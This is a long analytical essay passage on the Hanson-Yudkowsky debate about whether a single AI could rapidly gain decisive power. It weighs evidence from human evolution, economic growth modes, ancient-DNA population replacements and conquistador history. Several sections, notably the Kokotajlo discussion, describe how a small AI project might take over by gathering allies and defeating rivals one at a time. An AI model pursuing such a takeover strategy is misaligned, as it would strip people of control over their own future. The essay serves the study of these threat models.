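The growth of the human brain is evidence that individual thinking mattered too. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzees' and use about a fifth of the body's energy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) reasons that if extra thinking had stopped being useful, evolution would have shrunk brains as they became more efficient, to save energy. Brains grew instead, so better thinking must have kept helping human ancestors survive and reproduce.

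But a bigger brain may have helped because it let a child learn more from its elders, which would fit the toddler results. Brain size alone is also a poor guide to success, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

Yudkowsky presents the rest of the dispute as a series of objections and replies, starting with the fact that humans landed on the moon and chimpanzees did not. But humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. The more of the achievement someone attributes to population size or writing, the less they can attribute to the individual brain.

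The reply is that brains and communication were both necessary. Even if a device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the moon landing came from brains, because the landing would not have happened if either brains or communication had been missing.

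The evidence above fits that reply fairly well. Burke and Wills lacked the recipe despite having human brains, and the chimpanzees learned little from watching a trained companion. Children's skills for learning from each other are also features of their brains, so a species cannot get human culture without a change in brains. The remaining dispute is whether still better brains would bring another jump of the same size.

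### Has humanity already had the main gain?

Until a species can pass on what it learns, each generation starts more or less from nothing, but after that, knowledge adds up over centuries. A species crosses that threshold only once, and humans crossed it while other animals, which could not copy them, stayed behind. If most of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from crossing it, that is a reason not to expect an AI cleverer than people to gain a similar advantage over them, because people can already build on what earlier generations learned.

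Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just crossed the communication threshold. A surgeon spends years training a successor, who ends up with some of the surgeon's skill and none of the memories. AIs could copy whole skills exactly, which he compares to having thousands of telepathic Einsteins. On this view, humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, with nearly all the benefits still to come.

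Henrich's model supports the same conclusion. Exact copying would reduce the loss, α, to zero, so even a small group of AIs could keep very difficult skills. But copying would not by itself produce the variation that improvements come from, and complete sharing may reduce it. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* describes an experiment by Derex and Robert Boyd in which players looked for a virtual remedy to stop a virus. Better-connected groups did not always find the more complex remedies, possibly because people who see everything their companions do settle on the same approach too early. Identical copies of an AI might be even more prone to that.

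### The pooling example in numbers

Yudkowsky also argues against his own side that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to complete sharing. He compares groups of a thousand and a hundred million minds but does not commit to a formula. The simplest formula that gives his results multiplies the number of minds by the fraction of their knowledge they pool.

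| Group | Minds | Share pooled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few minds, slight pooling | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Many minds, no pooling | 100,000,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Few minds, complete pooling | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Many minds, slight pooling | 100,000,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 |

A thousand minds that pool 1% of what they know beat 100 million that pool nothing, much as a small band of humans might outdo any number of animals without culture. But a thousand AIs that pool everything lose by a factor of 1,000 to 100 million people who pool 1%, because perfect communication gives the AIs only a hundredfold advantage and the people outnumber them 100,000 to one.

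The first result is fairly robust. A score of zero is too low for the animals, since a mind that shares nothing still has its own ideas. But even if the large group scores 1, for its best lone thinker, the small group still scores higher, by 10 to 1.

The second result depends heavily on the number of AIs. With complete pooling, a million AIs would match the 100 million people, and anyone with enough computers can make a million copies of a program. The example also assumes that every mind does the same amount of thinking. A thousand AIs that each did as much thinking as a thousand people would also match the 100 million people.

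The comparison also assumes that the benefits rise in proportion to the share pooled. They might rise faster if complete pooling lets minds build on one another in ways that slight pooling doesn't. If they rise with the square of the share, the people's lead shrinks from 1,000 times to 10 times, and if they rise with the cube, the AIs win by 1,000 to 100. Nobody knows which version is most accurate, or whether any simple formula is accurate.

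A 1999 chess game shows that the number of people on a side can be a poor guide to its strength. More than 50,000 people took part at some point in a match against Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and typically about 5,000 people voted on each move. Yudkowsky reports that Kasparov won after 62 moves, though Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Chess rewards the best single line of thought, which puts crowds at a disadvantage. Many research problems are easier to divide among people.

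Finally, the example assumes that the two groups do not share knowledge. AIs that could read everything people publish would have the human pool as well as their own, for a total of 1,001,000 against 1,000,000. They would lead by only 0.1%, instead of trailing by a factor of 1,000. An AI project with access to human knowledge does not have to rebuild civilisation before it can compete, and what it gains from better communication among its AIs adds to the knowledge it shares with everyone else.

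### Other thresholds

Yudkowsky objects to the idea that a little sharing brings most of the benefit. If speech and writing had already delivered the main gain, he asks, why did the printing press and the later industrial revolution seem to bring so much more? The objection is fair, but the industrial revolution began about three centuries after the press and had many other causes, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better sharing.

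Yudkowsky also considers a threshold of generality, the ability to think about anything at all. Humans can grasp the number thirty-seven, and chimpanzees apparently cannot. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think every possible thought, so there are no superintelligences to worry about. Yudkowsky finds this less persuasive than the argument from communication. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and some probably never could, so human minds do not seem to have reached the limit of what a mind can understand. An immortal person could simulate John von Neumann's brain with pencil and paper and still not understand his thoughts.

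Together, the two thresholds are a serious reason not to expect AI to repeat the human leap. Most of the human lead over chimpanzees would come from many people sharing knowledge at a level of abstraction that chimpanzees cannot reach. Little of it would come from better brains as such, so there would be little reason to expect an AI with a still better mind to gain as much again. The gap between humans and chimpanzees may also exaggerate what better brains can do because, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano stresses, evolution did not select chimpanzees for being good at technology.

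Yudkowsky accepts that human ancestors crossed important thresholds but is extremely sceptical that there are no more ahead. Humans are a young species, and they cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite the code of their own minds or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. These are good reasons to think AIs could do things no human can, but weaker evidence that any of those abilities would bring gains as large as culture did. Yudkowsky also concedes that one can hardly test a claim about one-time gains against the record of past growth.

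## How much did the first humans, farmers and industrialists gain over everyone else?

In 2008, Robin Hanson collected some evidence from the history of growth on how far the first people with a new way of living pulled ahead of those without it. By his reckoning, early humans took almost everything, the first farmers took a good deal, and the first industrial countries took less still. He inferred that whoever is first with AI will probably gain only a moderate advantage.

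### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. People lived near subsistence for most of that time, so the early estimates of output are really estimates of population. Three growth modes fit the series well, each much faster than the one before. The table gives the figures from his preferred version, with the growth of the largest animal brains as a precursor.

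| What grew | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging economy | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming economy | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | about 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The 6.3 years in the last row is the doubling time the curve implies once industry has fully taken over from the older economy. Actual growth in the twentieth century was much slower. The economic historian Angus Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimated that world output grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, a rate that doubles output in 14 to 15 years, and by about 3% a year from then until 2001, a rate that doubles it in 23 years.

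Hanson uses rounder figures in his IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Output doubles every 250,000 years, then every 900, then every 15, and each new era grows 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is of similar size, he expects the economy to double every week to every month. This forecast fits the 6.3-year figure better than the 15-year one, because dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

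The forager estimate rests on very little evidence. Hanson assumes there were about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and 4 million people just before farming began. The population therefore doubled between eight and nine times, or once every 230,000 years if growth was steady, but two endpoints cannot show whether growth was steady. He concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

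His preferred curve also measures how each new economy combined with the old one. If x is what the old mode would produce and y is what the new mode would produce, total output is:

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two modes add up. When a is well above 1, the total is close to whichever is larger, so the new mode takes over abruptly. When a is below 1, each makes the other more productive and the changeover is gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. He finds the difference plausible because farmers and foragers competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming technology. The difference also matters for who gained, because foragers occupied land that farmers wanted, while a farming country could buy from or sell to an industrial one.

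### The record of who gained

According to Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* on Overcoming Bias, human ancestors passed through a few bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone alive now. Later waves of people leaving Africa seem to have displaced the earlier ones almost completely.

Farming brought a smaller advantage. According to Hanson, invading farmers supplied about 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali. The rest came from the previous inhabitants, who learned the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive.

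He treats Western Europeans as the first group to industrialize and puts them at about 18% of the world's population in 1500. He thinks it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them, so he concludes that their share of the world's population, counting descendants, grew by a factor of less than 2.5.

The last calculation contains two mistakes. 50% divided by 18% is about 2.8, not 2.5, and the 18% looks like a share of output rather than population. In Maddison's tables, Western Europe had 17.8% of world output in 1500 but only 13.1% of the population. Dividing 50% by 13.1% gives 3.8, so the corrected ceiling is about 50% higher than the one Hanson reported.

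Even 3.8 is small compared with what the first farmers probably gained. Hanson gives their share of the later population, 20% to 50%, but not their share at the start. If they started as 1% of the people in a region, a number chosen only for illustration, they multiplied their share by 20 to 50.

But the size of these multiples depends heavily on which group counts as first. A group with 13.1% of the world's people can multiply its share by 7.6 at most, even if it replaces everybody else. Britain, where the industrial revolution began, had 0.9% of the world's people in 1500, so its share could in principle have grown more than a hundredfold. A band of a few thousand early humans had even more room to grow. So some of the decline Hanson reports would appear whatever happened in history, because he starts with a tiny lineage and ends with a subcontinent.

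### Three reasons why the gains might have shrunk

A day later, in Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three explanations for the pattern.

Suppose a lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time before others find similar innovations. Doubling times have become much shorter while human generations have stayed about the same length, so each lead now spans fewer generations in which one lineage can outbreed another.

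Suppose, for illustration, that the lead lasts one full doubling time, a generation lasts 25 years, and the leading group grows 1% more per generation than its rivals. Foragers would have had about 9,000 generations, more than enough to far outgrow everyone else. Farmers would have had 36, enough to outgrow their rivals by a little over 40%. With output doubling every 15 years, an industrial lead would last less than one generation.

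Hanson admits that this explanation is sensitive to generation time, which AI could change greatly. If copying a program took an hour, a doubling time of one week would contain 168 generations. The owner would still need computers to run the copies, but with so many generations per doubling, the first explanation gives no reason to expect a small advantage and might even suggest a large one.

Hanson's second explanation is that people have become better at sharing information. If lineages cannot share what they know, an insight spreads mainly through its holders displacing everyone else, but sharing lets others adopt it without being displaced. Japan, for example, industrialised without Europeans replacing the Japanese, and its share of world output rose from 2.3% in 1870 to 7.8% in 1973, according to Maddison's figures. One of Hanson's readers doubted that AI would spread so easily, because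 farming and industrial techniques are hard to hide, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server.

The third explanation is interdependence, which makes it harder for groups to displace one another. Hanson's example is Britain, which began the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. He argues that as larger parts of the world come to depend on each other, it becomes harder for any small group to push the others aside.

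Maddison's numbers support the British example in the long run but not in the short run. Britain's share of West European output rose from 13% in 1700 to 27% in 1870, then fell back to 16% by 2001. British industrialists held a lead for several generations before their neighbours caught up.

Hanson considers the second and third trends fairly robust and concludes that the next transition will produce "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". Three or four transitions are little evidence for such a strong conclusion, and some of the accepted facts about them have changed since he wrote.

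### What ancient DNA has added

In 2008 nobody had yet compared living people with a Neanderthal genome. Geneticists published the first such results in 2010, which showed that modern humans had not simply replaced the Neanderthals but had also had children with them. *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* calls this revised account "leaky replacement".

Neanderthal DNA makes up only about 2% of the average genome outside Africa, according to *Our Tangled Family Tree*, and East Asians carry slightly more of it than Europeans. The share was not much larger soon after Neanderthals and modern humans met. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* gives 2.9% for some of the oldest known modern humans in Europe.

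These findings leave Hanson's first case mostly intact, because newcomers who supply about 98% of later ancestry have displaced nearly everyone. But the Neanderthals' small share doesn't show how one-sided the competition was, since peaceful mixing on equal terms would also produce 2% if there were 49 newcomers for every Neanderthal. The case also resembles humans and gorillas less than the species-level comparison suggests, because newcomers and Neanderthals were similar enough to have families together.

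The findings on farming are harder to reconcile with Hanson's figures. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019), in *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain*, compared the genomes of 6 foragers and 67 early farmers. Archaeologists had long disagreed about whether British foragers took up farming or farmers arrived from the European mainland. The genomes strongly favour the second explanation. About 74% of the farmers' ancestry went back to early farmers around the Aegean Sea, and most of the rest came from foragers their ancestors had met on the way. They had only about 10% extra forager ancestry compared with their close relatives, the early farmers of Iberia. The only clear sign of recent mixing came from western Scotland.

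Newcomers probably supplied around 90% of the ancestry of Britain's early farmers, far above Hanson's range of 20% to 50%. British foragers also had plenty of time to learn farming, since people on the neighbouring mainland had farmed for about a thousand years before it reached Britain.

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* describes a change in Denmark about 5,900 years ago that was as abrupt as Britain's, after which local foragers contributed little to the population. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, combined 317 newly sequenced genomes with published ones to study more than 1,600 ancient people. They found that farmers replaced foragers almost completely in many areas west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, while there was no large change in ancestry east of the line during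 the same period.

The eastern result gives little support to Hanson's account of locals who learned to farm. Many of the eastern groups went on hunting and gathering even after they began to make pottery, and farm animals and crops reached the eastern Baltic only about 4,800 years ago. These foragers survived mainly because the farmers did not come, so their survival is weak evidence of how well foragers could cope once farmers arrived.

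Hanson's range fits better in Iberia, where farmers spread quickly along the coasts and then gradually mixed with the local foragers. It may be reasonable for places like that, or for ancestry averaged over a whole continent after many rounds of mixing, but it is far too optimistic for the people who already lived in Britain or Denmark. In much of Europe, the advantage therefore fell less from early humans to farmers than Hanson thought, though it still fell from farmers to industrialists.

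### A replacement without a new growth mode

Britain went through a second population replacement about 1,500 years after the first, as the Bell Beaker culture spread. Archaeologists recognise this culture by its bell-shaped pots and by grave goods such as copper daggers. *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (Olalde et al., 2018) analysed DNA from 400 ancient Europeans, including 118 people from Britain who lived before or after the pots arrived. It found that people of mainland European ancestry replaced at least 90% of Britain's gene pool in the centuries after 2450 BC. A later study of 30 people from southwestern Britain, *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers*, found the same turnover there.

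Both populations already farmed, so this was not a case of farmers replacing foragers, and it falls outside Hanson's record of transitions between growth modes. That is a problem for his argument, because if one group can almost completely replace another without a new growth mode, then small gains at the transitions do not limit how much one group can gain over another.

The Beaker evidence also complicates Hanson's point about shared information. According to *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, most people in Iberia who used Beaker objects had local ancestry, so the style could spread between communities without much migration. In Britain, the style arrived with a new population. Communities could clearly copy one another in that period, but this did not protect the earlier British population from replacement.

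Genes cannot show whether the newcomers killed the earlier inhabitants, outbred them or moved into land that disease or hunger had already emptied. They also don't always show who had standing in the community. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* reports that newcomers replaced much of the population of Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, yet male lines from before their arrival survived into the Bronze Age.

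### Descendants and power

A reader of Hanson's post objected that what matters is inequality of power, "as vague as that is", rather than of reproductive success. Hanson had already partly granted this by mentioning that Western Europeans gained more in output than in descendants. The figures below, from Maddison's tables, show how much more. They combine Western Europe with what Maddison calls its offshoots (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

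| Year | Share of world population | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 14% | 25% |
| 1913 | 21% | 54% |
| 1950 | 19% | 57% |
| 2001 | 12% | 45% |

For much of the twentieth century these countries produced more than everyone else combined, although their share of the world's people was smaller in 2001 than in 1820. Population share therefore doesn't capture what they gained from going first. China's share of world output fell from 33% to 4.5% between 1820 and 1950, although its population grew by more than 40%.

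India is an even clearer case. Its population grew from 209 million in 1820 to 304 million in 1913, while Britain extended its control over nearly all of the country. Indians were doing well by Hanson's measure, but they had lost badly by the one that concerns people worried about AI, which is whether a group decides its own future.

So Hanson's count of descendants is some evidence that groups who adopt a new growth mode late will survive, but much weaker evidence that they will stay in charge of their own affairs. The species-level argument is about whether they stay in charge.

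Output has the opposite weakness, because a rich country can be weak and a poor one can have a large army. The output figures also leave Hanson a partial defence, because the industrial lead belonged to a group of countries that competed and fought with each other, and none of them ruled the rest of the world. Their combined share of output was falling by the end of the century.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

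The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are among the most extreme cases of a few people gaining power over many, even though they came before the industrial revolution and everyone involved belonged to the same species. According to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), a blogger's account, Hernán Cortés began his conquest of Mexico, an empire of about 6 million people, with about 400 Spanish soldiers. Francisco Pizarro set out against the Incas with about 180. Both forces later grew to over 1,000.

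The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these cases against a common argument about AI in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a 2020 talk that summarised his earlier essay. The argument is that a new AI in a laboratory would begin with very few resources, so to take over it would need godlike technology that made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that the conquistadors had no such technology. Their early guns took two minutes to reload, and they fought mostly with swords. Many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The conquistadors also came close to being wiped out several times.

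His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who took a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about six years, starting in 1506. Albuquerque's opponents had technology much closer to his own.

Kokotajlo explains such conquests as the gathering of allies. A conqueror wins obedience by looking like the claimant everyone else is about to obey, and by beating rivals one at a time. Each victory brings in more allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than all possible opponents at once. A participant in the discussion after the talk compared this to large fortunes. A moderate advantage can grow very large if each success helps bring about the next, so people can become extremely rich without being a million times cleverer or luckier than average. If this is right, the evidence on ordinary careers and incomes understates what an able agent could do when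 each victory makes the next easier.

One objection is that the allies did most of the conquering. By one estimate in the same discussion, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Mexico contained many peoples who were hostile to one another, and some wanted help against the Aztecs. Without them, a few hundred Spaniards would have had no chance. Afterwards the Spanish left much of the old order in place, ruling through local elites and taking over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so in parts of Mexico they replaced one set of imperial rulers with another.

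Kokotajlo could accept nearly all of this, since winning allies is central to his own explanation. But the objection does limit what the example proves. The example shows that a small force can win when a society is already divided and many people want its rulers gone, not that a small force can usually create those conditions.

The other objection is disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other illnesses from Europe. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, between Cortés's first entry into the city and his final siege. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro's main expedition, and the emperor's sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Maddison estimates that the population of Mexico fell from 7.5 million in 1500 to 2.5 million in 1600.

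Whether disease explains the conquests depends on how a society's power falls as its people die. Suppose an epidemic cut the Aztec empire's strength by 90%, which is more than the share of its people who had died at the time of the conquest. That would be like reducing 6 million people to 600,000, which is still 1,500 for each of the original 400 Spaniards. Disease would then leave most of the surprise unexplained. But an army that has lost its commanders, or a city where the healthy are all nursing the sick, may lose nearly all of its power while many of its people are still alive.

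The order of events suggests that disease was important but wasn't the whole explanation. Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler and won his most important allies before smallpox arrived. Albuquerque succeeded without help from new diseases, though his success is less surprising because he took ports rather than large inland empires.

Hanson's second and third explanations fit these cases quite well. Before 1492 the Americas had no lasting contact with Europe, so their peoples shared neither its technology nor its trade, and they suffered terribly when contact came. The Portuguese gained much less ground around the Indian Ocean, where merchants had exchanged goods and techniques for centuries. But a world average hides what happened to the losers. Latin America had only 4% of the world's population in 1500, so even its complete destruction would hardly have changed a count like Hanson's.

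Neither Cortés nor Pizarro kept the power he had won. The Spanish Crown took the government of Mexico from Cortés and sent a viceroy in 1535, and followers of a rival Spaniard killed Pizarro in 1541. The conquests are very strong examples of one society subduing another, but much weaker examples of one person, or one small party, coming to rule alone.

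## How did the two comparisons divide Hanson and Yudkowsky?

In late 2008, on the blog they then shared, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a small party could come to rule alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints those posts and some of the comments, along with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Hanson usually compared an AI project to a firm or a small team inside a much larger economy, which is the individual-level comparison with a team in place of the person. Yudkowsky compared such a project to the rise of humans, with a single AI in place of the species.

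### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool. People use tools to make better tools, and occasionally a group of tools improve one another unusually fast. These bursts usually end quickly, and Hanson counted at most three in human history big enough to start a new growth mode.

UberTool's managers think they have found a set of tools that will keep improving one another. They plan to sell a few minor patents, keep the important improvements to themselves and wait until their costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that the firm had even a tiny chance.

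Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains. He thought farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would not act like that.

The next day Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood very early what computers could do and ran a skilled team for years. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

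Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Hanson asked why, if the need for so many insights makes UberTool implausible, anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to improve itself until it takes over the world.

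Engelbart's case is more an illustration than a test. He never suggested that his team might take over the world, and even if one such team in 20 could do it, any single team would probably fail.

Yudkowsky replied by asking what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier successful world takeovers. He ruled out farming and industry, and his later posts suggest that he meant the first self-copying molecules and the human brain. He wrote that all life on Earth descends from that first replicator, and none of it from the mountains and hills. There was nobody outside to share improvements with, so the question of sharing didn't arise. Hanson accepted this history. It supports his view of what limits a lead if the first replicator took over partly because nothing else could copy its methods.

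### Improvements that lead to more improvements

Yudkowsky's own answer was that Engelbart had failed, where human brains had succeeded, because too little of his team's output went back into making the team more productive. He illustrated this kind of feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is below 1. With the 57th layer in place, k reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

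The same arithmetic applies to tools. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to k more. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, counting itself, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k stays above 1, the total keeps growing until the good ideas run out. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to improve either very little or very rapidly, depending on which side of such a threshold it fell. He warned that the analogy with nuclear fission was inexact, because every fission is alike but an AI has to find a new improvement each time.

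Hanson could accept most of this. In his three great bursts, improvements also led to more improvements, but across whole economies. In effect, he thought k could be above 1 for the economy while staying below 1 inside any one firm, because most of the improvements that a firm's work makes possible happen elsewhere. Yudkowsky described Hanson's view in much the same way in 2011, saying that no single pile goes critical if every project does only a small fraction of the world's thinking about AI.

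On 18 November 2008, Hanson summarised where he and Yudkowsky stood. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and said that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%. Hanson's figure for Yudkowsky may be far too low, since in 2011 Yudkowsky said there was "very strong reason to believe" in a localized intelligence explosion.

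### Why chimpanzees did not catch up

Five days later, Yudkowsky posted a dialogue called "Surprised by Brains". Two observers have watched the whole history of the universe without seeing an intelligence, and they argue about what the new creatures called humans might do. The Believer expects that brains and language will produce complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without producing any. Brains also have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, so the Skeptic cannot see how they would make anything.

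The Skeptic also doesn't see why humans should pull ahead of chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, so the Skeptic expects chimpanzees to be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, the economic principle of comparative advantage implies that humans should still gain from trading with them. The Believer answers that whatever a chimpanzee could give in return would not be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

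Even the Believer's boldest forecast is far too cautious. He predicts that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

The dialogue is a good warning against ruling out an event because nothing like it has happened before. It doesn't show that the event is likely, since anyone could write a similar dialogue about an invention that never worked.

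In a comment underneath, Hanson applied his point about shared information to species. Useful genetic information rarely crosses between species, so chimpanzees could not get the key brain innovations that early humans had stumbled on. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication. Hanson asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading the same way.

This explains both precedents by whether others can copy the innovator, who gets a moderate lead if they can and replaces them otherwise. The explanation doesn't fit some cases, such as the early farmers who replaced British foragers even though the foragers could learn. But it does mean that the species-level precedent is evidence for a takeover by one AI only if something prevents rivals from copying that AI.

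Yudkowsky saw an obvious barrier to humans sharing in the gains of an intelligence explosion, which would come mainly from rewriting mental software. Even if AIs traded improvements with one another, a human could not install a better algorithm in the cortex or swap in faster neurons. By the time technology made that possible, he argued, an AI could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch.

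Hanson replied that this left out the key point: why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would use them for war rather than trade.

By now the two men were answering different questions. Yudkowsky had described a barrier between AIs and humans, while Hanson was asking about a barrier between one AI and the rest. Both could be right if AIs shared every improvement with each other but people could adopt none of them. No AI would then rule the others, but humans might end up roughly where chimpanzees are now. Yudkowsky raised this possibility at the end of the 2011 debate, when he said that people with biological brains would be left behind even if no single project pulled ahead.

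People might still benefit from improvements they cannot install, for example by owning AI systems or buying what those systems produce. The barrier means that humans would depend on property and trade to share in the gains, but it does not by itself mean that they would lose out.

### A villain's island or a new species?

The trading firm Jane Street hosted the 2011 debate. The motion was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion will soon control a larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson argued against it.

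Yudkowsky described a scenario that someone else had called "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team combines a few deep insights of its own with published research and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson pointed out that while this AI grows, it has to outcompete the rest of the world, including everyone else working on AI.

Hanson compared the team to the villain in an old James Bond film, who lives on an island with minions in matching jumpsuits and has many inventions that nobody else has thought of. He also gave the example of Captain Nemo, who has his own submarine technology in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. Hanson said such characters make wonderful fiction, but in the real world a few isolated people do not out-invent everybody else.

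Yudkowsky saw the underlying question as whether the next big change would look more like the rise of human intelligence or the Industrial Revolution. He thought the AI projects of the time resembled species, which share genes only among their own members. The projects tended to write their own code and used little of what other projects had taught their systems. They did borrow published software libraries, but a project that used only published work and its own code would suffer less than a country that cut itself off from world trade.

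When Hanson returned to the Bond villain later in the debate, Yudkowsky said they didn't have to rely on fictional examples, because one species really had beaten all the others. Hanson answered, as he had in 2008, that humans could not share with other species.

Hanson also thought that AI projects would not stay separate. The first carmakers did not have to match their cars to any filling station or repair shop, but once there was a car industry, manufacturers and suppliers had to make their products fit together. He expected an economy of smart machines to develop common standards for the same reason.

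That is plausible if an industry of capable AI systems exists before any one of them can take over. Yudkowsky expected a research project to build the decisive system as a prototype, before any such industry existed. The car example doesn't help resolve that disagreement, since no early car could have stopped other people from building cars.

### Architecture or content?

Hanson suggested that the dispute came down in part to how much of a mind's power comes from its architecture and how much from its content. He used "architecture" to mean a mind's basic design, including how it learns, and "content" to mean the mass of particular knowledge, skills and routines it has picked up.

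The distinction matters for a takeover because one team can monopolise a few large insights more easily than many small ones. If two equally good teams race for a single decisive insight, one of them gets all of it. If they race for 100 insights of equal value, each team will usually find between 40 and 60, so they will have different strengths but neither will be far ahead overall.

Hanson thought minds were like cities. New York has roads and subway lines in the wrong places, but a planner who laid out a much better city in the desert would not attract many New Yorkers. People value a city mostly for the other people in it and the many specific things they do there. Similarly, he thought a mind was powerful because it contained many good parts. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

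Yudkowsky's main evidence was biological. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas, though some of ours are larger. The two lineages separated only about 5 million years ago, so evolution had no time to make many complicated changes. Chimpanzees have knowledge of their own, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but it gives them no advantage over humans in any science. He also argued that a body plan with roughly 30,000 genes leaves little room for an elaborate brain design. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights into intelligence, and probably not a hundred.

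The argument from genes is weaker than it looks, because a newborn baby has all its genes and can do almost nothing. A small amount of genetic information can produce a very capable adult only because the child learns so much from other people, and what the child learns is what Hanson meant by content.

Hanson granted that some change in humans, perhaps in the architecture, let them build up culture, but he asked how many more such changes remained to be found. He thought that a group of people with better brains, isolated in a forest, would still be outcompeted by the rest of humanity because of everything it has accumulated. He also doubted that chimpanzees fail to find work in human society mainly because they lack intelligence. Few animals are willing to take orders, and a chimpanzee that does a job well for hours may smash everything the next week.

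Yudkowsky thought that one or two more changes might be enough. In his view, the human change had cut the time it took to produce new content from millions of years to hours, and another change might cut it again. The experiments with toddlers and apes suggest why the two men found this so hard to settle. Children's skill at learning from others counts as architecture, but it is valuable because of the content it lets them absorb.

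The evidence from the AI program Eurisko was just as ambiguous. Its author, Douglas Lenat, had designed it to modify itself, and it improved for a while before slowing down. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, so he began a new system, Cyc, and his team gave it a great deal of knowledge. Hanson took this as support for his view. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had not taken off after many years. Each had a point, since the two programs together suggest that an AI needs both a large store of knowledge and a good way of learning from it.

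### Does a great potential favour one project?

Yudkowsky then compared the speeds of processors and neurons. A laptop's processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A machine that could do what a brain does a million times faster would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. Yudkowsky said it would cover the time since Socrates in eight hours, though 2,400 years divided by a million is closer to 21 hours. The comparison also overstates the laptop's advantage, because billions of neurons work at the same time and each processor cycle does very little.

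Hanson objected instead that everyone else would have fast machines in their basements too. In his summary a few days later, he refused to count the general advantages of computer hardware and editable code as reasons to expect a takeover, because all the competing AI teams would have them.

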